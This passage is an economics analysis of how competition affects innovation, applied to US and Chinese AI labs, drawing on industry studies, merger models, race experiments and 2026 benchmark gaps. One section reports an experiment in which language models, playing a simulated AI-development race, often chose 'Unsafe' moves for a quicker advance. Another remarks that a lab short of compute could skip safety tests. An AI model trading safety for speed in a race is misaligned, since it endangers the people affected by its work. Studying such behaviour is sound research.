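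When the regression includes both the industry-wide decline and the effect of direct competition, its coefficients imply that direct competition fully offsets the decline only for about the 5% of firms most similar to the newcomers. Direct competition made a firm innovate more than others in its industry, but this doesn't mean that Chinese competition increased American innovation overall.

### From Chinese goods to Chinese AI models

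The import studies come closest to the US labs' situation, because the newcomers competed largely on price, as many Chinese labs do. If the US labs respond like the companies that Autor and colleagues studied, a weaker Chinese presence would leave them with more revenue and they would do more research. If they respond like the European firms, they would do less research, because they would have less competition to escape.

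Which is more likely depends partly on how the labs pay for research. Imports did more damage to less profitable companies, and the cartels Kang studied innovated more when they had more money. So a lab that can't easily raise money from investors has more to gain from taking over Chinese customers. For a lab with plenty of money, revenue matters less and pressure from rivals matters more.

The studies also all show that strong firms tend to respond to a new rival by innovating, while weak ones cut back. This fits the escape-competition effect and suggests that the US leaders, as strong firms, will keep racing as long as they compete closely with each other. But none of the studies tests whether a weaker third rival leads to more innovation when two strong firms are already level, which we would need to know to judge the effect of a distant Chinese lab.

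The entry and import studies are all about rivals that gained ground, and the effect of losing a rival may not be the exact reverse. Bloom, Romer and their co-authors think European firms innovated partly because Chinese competition left skilled staff with less to do, so the firms moved them into research. If the competition had then disappeared, the firms might have kept those staff in research. A company that closed a laboratory because of imports may not reopen it when the imports stop. The evidence is easier to apply if export controls stop Chinese labs from gaining customers, since the studies also compare firms that lost more business to China with firms that lost less.

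It is also unclear where AI labs would be on the British curve. Suppose a lab has sales of $20 billion and spends $8 billion on serving its customers and $18 billion on research. It loses $6 billion, so its Lerner index is −0.3 and the measure of competition is 1.3. If research doesn't count as a cost, the lab has a margin of 60% and the measure is 0.4. Both figures are outside the range of the British data, which ran from 0.87 to 0.99. The first would suggest intense price competition, although the loss comes entirely from research.

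Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI. A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention, and labs often prefer secrecy, as OpenAI did with the methods behind o1. A change in patent law can also alter the count, as Correa suspected of the court created in 1982. Productivity isn't a much better guide to the frontier. Griffith and Van Reenen point out that most firms raise their productivity by adopting what others have already invented. A study of AI labs would need to measure how capable their models are or how much work goes into improving them.

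Averages can mislead when an industry has only three or four firms. Aghion and colleagues measured patents per firm. Suppose that four labs make 10, 10, 8 and 2 advances a year. If the weakest one closes and nothing else changes, the average rises from 7.5 to 9.3, although the total falls from 30 to 28. Neither figure shows whether the best model improved faster. Finding that out requires following each firm separately.

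## Evidence from industries with few firms: processors, disk drives and mergers

Economists have followed every important firm in a few concentrated industries for a decade or more. Even there, they can't measure how competition affects innovation simply by comparing the years before and after a firm left, because such exits are rare and the number of firms depends partly on how well each of them innovated in the past.

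Many economists therefore use a *structural model*. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes the usual framework. In each period, firms set prices, which affect current profits, and choose how much to invest, which affects future profits. Each firm does the best it can given its rivals' strategies, and those strategies depend only on the current state of the market, such as whose product is better.

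Researchers first use data to estimate how much buyers care about price and quality, and what the product costs to make. They then look for the research costs at which the firms' actual decisions would make sense. With these estimates, they can remove a firm from the model, work out how the others would behave, and simulate the industry again. The simulated industry has never existed, so the accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the model.

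### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, applied this method to personal computer processors. Intel and AMD sold about 95% of them. The data covered prices, market shares, production costs and research spending for each quarter from 1993 to 2004. Goettler and Gordon measured innovation by processor speed on benchmark tests, which avoids the problems with patents.

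Intel was ahead or level in 83% of the quarters, and AMD spent about a quarter as much as Intel on research. The two companies licensed much of their technology to each other, so in the model a firm that is behind can advance more easily. This *spillover* plays a similar role to the copying rate in the step-by-step model.

Processors are *durable goods*, which buyers can use for years. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, and people upgraded about every 3.3 years. Someone with an Intel chip would buy another only if it was enough of an improvement. Even as a monopolist, Intel would therefore have had to compete with the chips it had already sold. Competition from AMD gave Intel a second reason to innovate, but also reduced Intel's profit on each upgrade.

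Goettler and Gordon simulated the processor industry with Intel and AMD as they were, with a firm identical to Intel in place of AMD, and with Intel alone. In their model, each advance makes the best processor 20% faster.

| | Intel and AMD | Two equal Intels | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $147 | $297 |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $652 million | $1,672 million |
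| Chance per quarter that the best processor advances | 59.9% | 50.1% | 62.4% |
| Consumers' total benefit, compared with Intel alone | 4.2% higher | 5.4% higher | – |

Without AMD, innovation would have been 4.2% faster, and the best processor would have become about 58% faster each year instead of 55%. Research spending would have doubled to produce that small gain. Prices would have been about 50% higher, and consumers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year, even after allowing for the better chips.

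The 4.2% figure is too small to rely on. In the simulation with AMD, Intel advances in 59.7% of quarters, but it actually advanced in 55.7%. That error is larger than the simulated difference between having AMD in the market and not having it. It is safer to conclude that AMD had a large effect on prices and little effect on the pace of innovation.

If Intel had faced an equal rival, the rival would have had a much larger effect on innovation. Removing it would have sped up innovation by 25%, because equal firms compete so hard on price that they earn less from research. The escape-competition effect alone would predict the opposite. The result is partly due to spillovers, which make it easy to regain a lost lead. With the estimated spillover, being ahead instead of behind is worth $75 billion to a firm, and without any spillover it would be worth over $300 billion.

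Goettler and Gordon also simulated shutting AMD out of part of the market, because AMD had accused Intel of doing this. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. Innovation was fastest, at 4.8% above the original rate, when AMD could reach only half of the buyers. The gain was 4.2% when AMD was excluded completely, so in this model weakening a rival has about as much effect on the leader as removing it.

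### Whether AI models are durable goods

The result for Intel depends heavily on the durability of processors. When Goettler and Gordon modeled both firms as setting prices as if past sales didn't affect future demand, innovation was about 2% faster with AMD than without it.

Most customers of the leading US labs don't own the models they use. They pay by the month or by usage, so a lab keeps earning money from a customer who is happy with last year's model. The lab can also withdraw the old model. A lab with no rivals would therefore have less need than Intel had to improve on its own earlier products, and could more easily slow down.

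Market growth also affects innovation. First-time buyers have no old processor to compare with a new one, so a monopolist can sell to them without innovating much. The model adds new buyers equal to 2.6% of the market each quarter. Goettler and Gordon found that two firms would innovate faster than one if new buyers arrived fast enough. AI has gained new users much faster than 2.6% a quarter, which is another reason not to expect a single AI lab to innovate as Intel would without a rival.

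Models with downloadable weights are the exception, because customers can keep running them even if the developer closes. US labs would still have to offer those customers something better, though this pressure would fade as the models became outdated.

Goettler and Gordon also tried a version of their model without durable goods, which is probably closer to AI. As the two firms' products became easier to substitute for each other, firms that were level did more research and a firm that was behind did less, as in the step-by-step model. The leader did more research too, so there was no inverted-U.

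### Disk drives: from a dozen firms to three

About a dozen companies made hard disk drives in the mid-1990s, and twenty years later there were three. Most of the others had disappeared through mergers. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) uses this history to study how far an industry should consolidate.

Igami and Uetake estimated demand from worldwide disk-drive sales between 1996 and 2016. They inferred each firm's production cost from its market share, assuming that firms that sold more had lower costs. They then estimated the costs of innovating, merging and entering the industry from how often firms did each. According to their 2019 slides, an advance at the frontier cost nearly 80% more than a step by a firm catching up, though the estimates are imprecise.

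The incentive to innovate rose as the number of firms increased from one, then levelled off. Igami and Uetake call this a *plateau* and, in a post for LSE Business Review, say it begins at four or five firms. They explain that a strong firm doesn't care whether its thirteenth competitor survives. A weak firm in a crowded industry has little reason to invest because it will probably leave anyway.

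They also simulated different merger policies. A policy with a threshold of three, for example, blocks any merger once only three firms remain. This is close to what US authorities do. Between 1996 and 2011, they blocked every high-tech merger that would have reduced three firms to two, a third of those from four to three, and none from five to four.

| Authorities block mergers once this many firms remain | Mergers | Innovations by all firms | Average technology of the best firm |
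|---|---|---|---|
| One (all mergers allowed) | 6.1 | 45.5 | 13.62 |
| Two | 4.9 | 47.8 | 13.71 |
| Three (close to actual policy) | 4.2 | 48.8 | 13.73 |
| Six | 2.7 | 50.5 | 13.75 |

Compared with a merger threshold of three firms, allowing every merger reduces the number of innovations by about 7%, while a stricter threshold of six increases it by 3.5%. Stricter rules achieve little because authorities can't stop weak firms from going out of business.

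The frontier changes much less than the number of innovations. With all mergers allowed, the best firm's average technology is less than 1% lower, apparently because most of the lost innovations are steps by firms that were catching up. But the welfare of buyers and firms, which is Igami and Uetake's main concern, falls significantly if authorities allow mergers down to two firms or one.

The exact threshold is also uncertain. In a 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake concluded that the best policy would stop mergers when five or fewer firms were left. In the final version, they found that the three-firm rule was already about right and that a stricter one would bring little gain.

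Studies of disk drives and processors seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether monopoly reduces innovation, but how they treat durability can explain much of the difference. Disk drives last for years too, but Igami and Uetake argue that new processors and operating systems determine when people replace their computers. Their model therefore doesn't make a disk-drive maker compete with its own past sales. Without that pressure, a monopolist has less reason to innovate, as Goettler and Gordon also found when the firms in their model ignored durability.

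### How a merger changes the incentive to do research

When two rivals merge, one company controls both of their labs. Suppose two labs are each trying to develop a new product. A lab that succeeds alone earns 100, and if both succeed, they earn 30 each. An independent lab therefore gains 30 from succeeding even if its rival also succeeds. A merged company earns 100 from one product and 110 from both, so the second success adds only 10, because the second product mostly takes sales from the first. The merged company will therefore put less effort into each lab.

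The main argument that mergers harm innovation is that they reduce rivalry. *Horizontal mergers and product innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2018) simulates this effect together with an opposing one: a merged company can stop its two products from undercutting each other, which makes having both more profitable. In the simulations, this opposing effect was weaker than the loss of rivalry, and mergers reduced both innovation and consumer welfare. The simulations assumed that the merger neither cut costs nor helped the labs share knowledge.

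*Mergers and Investments in New Products* (D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues, 2026) shows that a merger of two equal labs with no other rivals can also increase effort. This happens if a second success adds more to the merged company's profit than it would earn for an independent lab. In the example, effort would rise if the company earned 150 from both products, since the second would then add 50 instead of 30. If the products were identical and independent labs competed the price down to cost, a second success would be worth nothing with or without the merger, so the merger wouldn't change their effort.

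Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo made a different objection in 2018. As D'Annunzio and colleagues explain it, the merged company may do better by dividing its research unevenly. If two labs each have a 50% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. If their combined budget would give a single lab an 80% chance, the company should fund only that lab. Independent rivals wouldn't do this, because neither would agree to stop. The argument works only if the returns from giving one lab more money don't diminish too quickly.

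In both kinds of model, the labs are trying to create a new product, but AI labs mostly improve products they already sell. *Mergers and Demand-Enhancing Innovation* (Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili, 2024) analyses this case. It finds that a merger without other benefits reduces research that only makes the product cheaper to produce. The merged company charges more and sells less, so a saving on each unit is worth less in total. For AI, this would apply to research that makes existing models cheaper to run.

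Bourreau and colleagues compare two ratios for research that improves quality. If a lab raises its price and loses 100 customers, of whom 40 go to its merger partner, the *price diversion ratio* is 40%. If it improves its model and gains 100 customers, of whom 70 come from the partner, the *innovation diversion ratio* is 70%. When the second ratio is higher, as in this example, the merger weakens the incentive to innovate, apart from any effect through higher prices and lower sales. The case against a merger of leading AI labs is therefore stronger if a better model takes most of its new customers from the other leading labs than if it mainly attracts people who weren't using AI at all.

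Carl Shapiro, an economist who has worked on merger cases for the US government, proposed three principles in a 2012 essay. Firms innovate more if a better product would win or protect profitable sales (*contestability*), if they can keep more of the benefit from their innovations (*appropriability*), and if they can combine skills or assets that work better together (*synergies*). A merger can affect all three. If a Chinese lab closed rather than merged, US labs would gain no synergies, because no firms would be combining. They might keep more of the benefit from their research if the Chinese lab had been copying them. Contestability would hardly change as long as several US labs were still competing for each other's customers.

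### Research after actual mergers

Bourreau and colleagues describe the measured effects of mergers on innovation as mixed. In one of the clearer studies, Justus Haucap, Alexander Rasch and Joel Stiebale (2019) found that patenting and research spending fell substantially after mergers between drug companies in Europe, both at the merged companies and at their rivals. Drug companies sometimes merge because they have few promising products left, so some of the decline at the merged companies might have happened without the merger.

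The decline at the rivals is harder to explain with the simpler theories. In the model of D'Annunzio and colleagues, a merger gives the remaining rival more reason to do research because the merged company charges higher prices, and the two firms never both reduce their effort. In the model of Haucap and co-authors, one firm can be worse at research than the others, and a merger can then reduce every firm's research. AI labs also differ in research ability, so a merger between two of them wouldn't necessarily make the others work harder.

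A break-up is the reverse of a merger. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a 2020 study by Watzinger and co-authors, which found that innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But the break-up mainly separated local telephone companies from the business that supplied their equipment and long-distance lines, rather than dividing one research laboratory into two equal competitors. It therefore provides little evidence about how the number of AI labs affects innovation.

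### Losing a close rival and losing a distant one

The model of D'Annunzio and colleagues can also show what happens when a lab closes instead of merging. As in the earlier example, a lab earns 100 if it succeeds alone, and two successful labs earn 30 each. If all three succeed, each earns 10. Each lab chooses its chance of success and pays 50 times the square of that chance. After a merger, a company with two successful products is assumed to earn 110 if the third lab fails. If the third lab also succeeds, the company earns 35 and the third lab earns 12.

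| Labs in the race | Each lab's chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal labs | 46% | 84% |
| Three equal labs, two of which merge | 41% for each merged lab, 51% for the other | 83% |
| Two equal labs and a follower with a fixed 5% chance | 58% for each equal lab | 83% |
| Two equal labs alone | 59% | 83% |

If one of three equal labs closes, the other two increase their chances of success by more than a quarter. The chance that anyone succeeds still falls slightly, because the third lab is no longer trying. If two labs lead and the third, a follower, closes, the leaders raise their chances by only about 2%, and the chance that anyone succeeds hardly changes. A follower that is unlikely to succeed takes little away from the leaders' expected rewards, so they gain little when it closes.

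The example probably exaggerates how much harder the surviving labs would work after losing a close rival, because these labs have no existing profit for that rival to threaten. It is more reliable for the distant follower, which has little effect either way.

Intel's case gives one reason a distant follower might still matter. When Goettler and Gordon removed the spillover and made the two firms otherwise equal, a firm gave up research once it was seven steps behind, with a chip less than a third as fast as the leader's. The leader then advanced in fewer than half of all quarters, compared with 62% for a monopolist. The follower no longer threatened the leader's position, but its old chips still limited the leader's price. Without that firm, the leader would have innovated at least 25% faster.

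That result depends on there being only one leader. Two level leaders that compete on price already limit what each other can charge.

The disk-drive study comes closest to the situation of the Chinese labs because it includes strong firms, weak firms and more than two competitors. If the plateau for AI also begins at about four or five firms, the three to five US companies that Amodei counted are close to it even without counting any Chinese labs. Losing a Chinese lab far behind the frontier would then barely change the US companies' incentive to innovate, but losing one of the US leaders could reduce it, especially if only two or three of them are close to the frontier.

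## Laboratory experiments on closeness and racing

Companies differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell from industry data what adding or removing a rival would have changed. In a laboratory, they can give two people identical research costs, set the gap between them and change one thing at a time. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* to test the step-by-step model, which predicts that tougher price competition makes neck-and-neck firms do more research and followers less.

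### The step-by-step model with paid players

Two participants compete for points, and neither can lead by more than one. In each round, one of them can buy a chance of gaining a point. If they are level, the computer picks who can buy. Otherwise, only the participant who is behind can. A 10% chance costs 6 units of play money, a 20% chance costs 24 and a 40% chance costs 96, so doubling the chance quadruples the cost, as in the model. The participant who is behind also gets 30 percentage points added to their chance for free, which represents copying.

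At the end of each round, a player who was ahead earned 200 units, worth one Swiss franc, and a player who was behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 units each in one version (Δ = 0.5) and nothing in the other (Δ = 1), the two ends of the model's scale of price competition. Everyone played both versions, and the computer chose the starting position at random. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of stopping in some sessions and a 10% chance in others, so pairs could expect either a very short race or one of about ten rounds.

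If both players cared only about their expected earnings, the rules in Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues' instructions imply that they would buy roughly these chances:

| | Level player | Follower (on top of the free 30 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Short race, level players earn 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Short race, level players earn nothing | 19% | 0% |
| Long race, level players earn 100 | 17% | 17% |
| Long race, level players earn nothing | 35% | 5% |

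As predicted, with tougher competition, level players invested significantly more (the escape-competition effect) and followers invested less, especially when the race was likely to be short (the Schumpeterian effect). Pairs also spent less of their time level (the composition effect). A second experiment added an intermediate degree of competition and had pairs take turns to invest over 50 rounds.

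The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the patent data, because the researchers set the level of competition themselves. They support the view that neck-and-neck US labs do more research when they compete harder on price. But the leader in the first experiment could never invest, so the results don't show how a leader responds when its follower drops back.

### Effort at different gaps

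In Kassab and Xie's experiment, both players could invest in every round. The 94 participants played 470 races to collect 16 points and win a prize of 20 units. Each round, a player chose no effort, low effort (one point, at a cost of 0.2) or high effort (two points, at a cost of 0.8). If both invested, each gained an extra point from the other's work. Some races started level and others with a gap of two or four points.

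The theory behind the experiment builds on the two-speed race of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a follower two or more steps behind gives up and the leader slows down. The participants behaved less starkly:

| Average effort per round (0 to 2) | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Leaders made about 12% less effort than tied players, and followers made about half as much. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, yet followers kept making an effort, which may be one reason leaders relaxed so little. If AI labs behave the same way, a Chinese lab that is behind could keep racing even when the theory predicts it would stop.

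Other experiments mostly support the finding that closeness raises effort. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. Investment was highest when rivals were close, but in most versions one player tended to gain a lasting lead. In theory, small changes to the rules should have determined whether a lasting lead emerged, but players' strategies changed much less than predicted.

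Zizzo's earlier patent-race experiment is the main exception. As Kassab and Xie describe it, leaders invested no more than followers, and investment didn't change with the gap between them in the way the theory predicted. Success in that experiment depended partly on luck, whereas effort in Kassab and Xie's experiment always produced points. The exception matters because AI research is uncertain too.

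### Position and risk-taking

Effort in these experiments costs money but never causes harm. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a risk of harm in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. A Safe move advanced a player 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps.

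Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps then won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

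Only a winner, or players who tied, risked losing what they had earned in the race. A winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all of it, depending on the version of the experiment. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time had half that chance.

The main analysis covers 338 people. They played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the two higher risks. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

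The rules help explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always plays Safe. If the other player does the same, they tie and earn 59 units each. If the other player plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize but runs a 10% risk of losing everything, for expected earnings of about 99 units. A small departure from safety is therefore very profitable against a careful rival, as in several of the equilibrium models of AI races.

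The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. When a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had been Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. For example, a player who chose Unsafe 50% of the time when level would choose it 57% of the time when one step behind. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11), and Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis in advance.

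After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, leaders were if anything slightly more likely than followers to take risks, possibly because Unsafe moves are faster and the players who make them tend to get ahead. The experiment also can't show whether level players took more risk than both leaders and followers, because the analysis assumes that the gap has a linear effect.

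Followers might also play Unsafe for a simpler reason. A player who is sure to lose can't suffer the setback and earns more in every round by playing Unsafe. But a real lab in second place could still cause a disaster, and would suffer from it too.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe play was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56% for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

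People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and human players produced all eleven. GPT-5-nano's races fell almost entirely into three of them and Claude Opus 5's into two. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while the gap best predicted what GPT-5-nano did.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. The figures by position come from races in which the prompt didn't give the model an attitude to risk.

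| Share of Unsafe moves | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three players | 16% | 84% |
| Four players | 27% | 87% |
| Five players | 22% | 84% |
| Leading or tied for the lead | 20% | 84% |
| In the middle | 30% | 85% |
| Last | 33% | 87% |

Adding players did not consistently increase risk-taking, but the payoffs in each round also change with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of player count. GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, but this reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as tolerant of risk. It then played Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested with such descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than position did.

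Some of the models probably did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. When they presented the same game through different stories, its share of Unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. These results are better evidence of how models respond to prompts than of how AI companies compete.

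### Pushing a follower further back

The experiments give fairly good evidence that closeness raises effort and much weaker evidence that being behind raises risk-taking. If both effects are real, export controls that pushed a Chinese lab further behind could lead it to do less research but take more risks in the research it did.

*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) offers a theoretical reason for this. In its model, conventional research becomes more expensive as a follower falls further behind, because the follower has more to learn before it can pass the leader. An unconventional method is less likely to work, but its cost doesn't depend on the gap. A follower that is far enough behind therefore switches to the unconventional method, and a single success puts it in front. Such a method need not be dangerous, since it could be a new way to train models with fewer chips. But a lab that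 can't get more computing power can also save time by skipping safety tests.

The effect on the leader depends on who its closest rival is. If a US lab's only serious rival were Chinese, Kassab and Xie's results suggest that a wider gap would make the US lab try a little less hard. Amodei's hope that a lead can give a lab time for safety also has some support, because participants with a longer lead played Safe more often after both sides had done so. But if two US labs are level, they remain in the position where participants tried hardest, however far a third lab falls behind.

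Risk-taking by the follower might also spread. People tended to respond to an Unsafe move with one of their own, and Fernández Domingos and Han's data show no clear sign that a longer lead weakened this response. A US lab might therefore take less care after hearing that a rival far behind it had cut corners. But each player in the experiment had only one rival, and a US lab would probably pay more attention to other US labs.

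Level rivals may also find it easier to agree to hold back. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could do their research jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as the finish approached. An agreement between level AI labs might weaken in the same way when the labs think a decisive advance is near.

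### What the experiments leave out

All the experiments with people have two players, so they can't show how two tied leaders respond when a third player leaves. They also keep the prize the same size regardless of the gap between the players, so they can't show whether US labs would race harder if they took over Chinese rivals' customers.

The stakes were also tiny. Kassab and Xie's participants earned an average of 29 Canadian dollars for about two hours, including a 10-dollar show-up fee. Someone who risks a £2 prize may be much bolder than an executive who risks a company, although executives mostly risk other people's money. Each participant decided alone, whereas an AI lab's decisions also involve investors, a board and safety staff who may disagree. Participants could also see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, which AI labs often can't.

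Fernández Domingos and Han's race also has no hazard externality, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. If it hurt the rival too, people might take more risks, or they might hold back out of concern for others.

A more direct test would start with two level players and a third far behind, then remove the third from half of the races. In some of those races, the remaining two would share a larger prize, so that researchers could separate the effect of losing a rival from the effect of gaining its market.

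## What the AI firms' behaviour shows: gaps, releases, spending and reactions to rivals

Unlike players in laboratory experiments, AI labs have investors to satisfy, models they keep secret, and several rivals, some closer to them in capability than others. Their behaviour since 2025 gives some idea of which rivals they respond to, and how.

### How close the US leaders are

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines benchmarks of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. It changed the tests several times in 2026, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. The table gives each lab's best score.

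| Date in 2026 | Version | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 4.1 | 60 | 59 | 50 or less | 57 |
| September | 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 42 or more |
| 27 October | 5 | 58 | 57 | 50 | 46 |
| 28 October | 5 | 58 | 57 | 59 | 46 |
| 18 November | 5 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 46 |

All three US labs led at some point in the year. OpenAI led in January, and Google took the lead in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports. Anthropic took first place on 9 June with Claude Fable 5 and stayed there until OpenAI tied with it in September. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google retook the lead on 28 October. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows Anthropic leading again in November. Arbel and Tokson describe labs that swap places every month, which fits the autumn better than the summer.

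A gap of a few points may depend on the choice of tests. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Later that month, Artificial Analysis changed two of the tests and reported the two models tied. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were level at the end of September, but four weeks later, under version 5 of the test suite, Argon was seven points behind.

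The research organisation Epoch AI has a separate Capabilities Index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 159.4, 156.6 and 156.2. The gap between first and third is less than three months of progress at that rate, and the margins of error overlap. The three labs could fairly be called neck-and-neck then, and again in November.

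It was a poor description of Google in between. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists six labs with a model above 50 in mid-July, including the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Z.ai but not Google. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth. Eight weeks later, Google was first. A low score therefore doesn't show that a lab is a distant rival, at least if it has plenty of computing power.

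### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Most estimates put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14, and that American models set every record on its index in that period. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

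Epoch AI reports a shorter lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. The highest-scoring ones in its data are Chinese. But it also reports an average gap of eight points, and the frontier usually takes about seven months to advance that far. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big jump, a follower can be many points behind a model that is only a few weeks old.

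scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the lag also depends on which US model one compares. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Either number could serve as the lag. A third method takes the 6.1 points between Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's best model that day and divides them by the usual rate of progress, which gives about five months.

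Other estimates give the gap as a percentage of a benchmark score. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures describe near-parity, but they can't be converted into a time lag, because the last few per cent of a benchmark can take longer to gain than all the rest.

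The measured gap can also change when the index's tests change. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, three points behind the leader. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed GPT-6 Astra in October. Within days, version 5 of the index replaced the tests, and the same model's distance from the leader grew from three points to 12. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had widened it to 19.

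Chinese models are much closer to US models on some tasks than on others. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. On a similar test with scientific tasks, it scored 34%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and found it far below that of the newest US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

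On this evidence the Chinese labs are followers, but the best of them are not yet distant followers. In July, Moonshot was closer to first place than Google was. Export controls might still leave the best Chinese labs far behind in time.

The size of the gap also depends on what the US labs do. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, talent and data from those that come from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of US models in research. If much of China's progress comes from the US, Chinese labs would slow down when US labs did. A US lab with a six-month lead could then pause more safely than if Chinese progress were independent.

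### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates compare models that outsiders could test, and labs often have better ones they haven't released. OpenAI presented its o3 reasoning model on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 between those dates. On Epoch's index, R1 was about three points behind o1, OpenAI's best released reasoning model at the time, and more than seven behind the version of o3 that OpenAI later released. R1 therefore lagged o1 by about three months, and o3 by about six if o3 was already that good in December.

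Access to a new model can also be partial. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis ranked them. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first by four points while customers couldn't use it. Google had expected to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro that month but was still working on it in September. Google's tenth place reflected what it had released, and its rivals had reason to think it had something better. A lab that plans its research around its rivals has to guess at their unreleased models, so public rankings are an imperfect guide to what it is reacting to.

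### How often the labs release models

Time between releases is the easiest measure of effort to collect, but one of the least reliable. According to release dates from Epoch and Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 came about 14, 4, 8, 4, 7, 11, 8 and 11 weeks apart. Releases were most frequent in the winter of 2025–26 and have slowed since. Smaller models can follow each other much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI released a successor to one within a week (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026).

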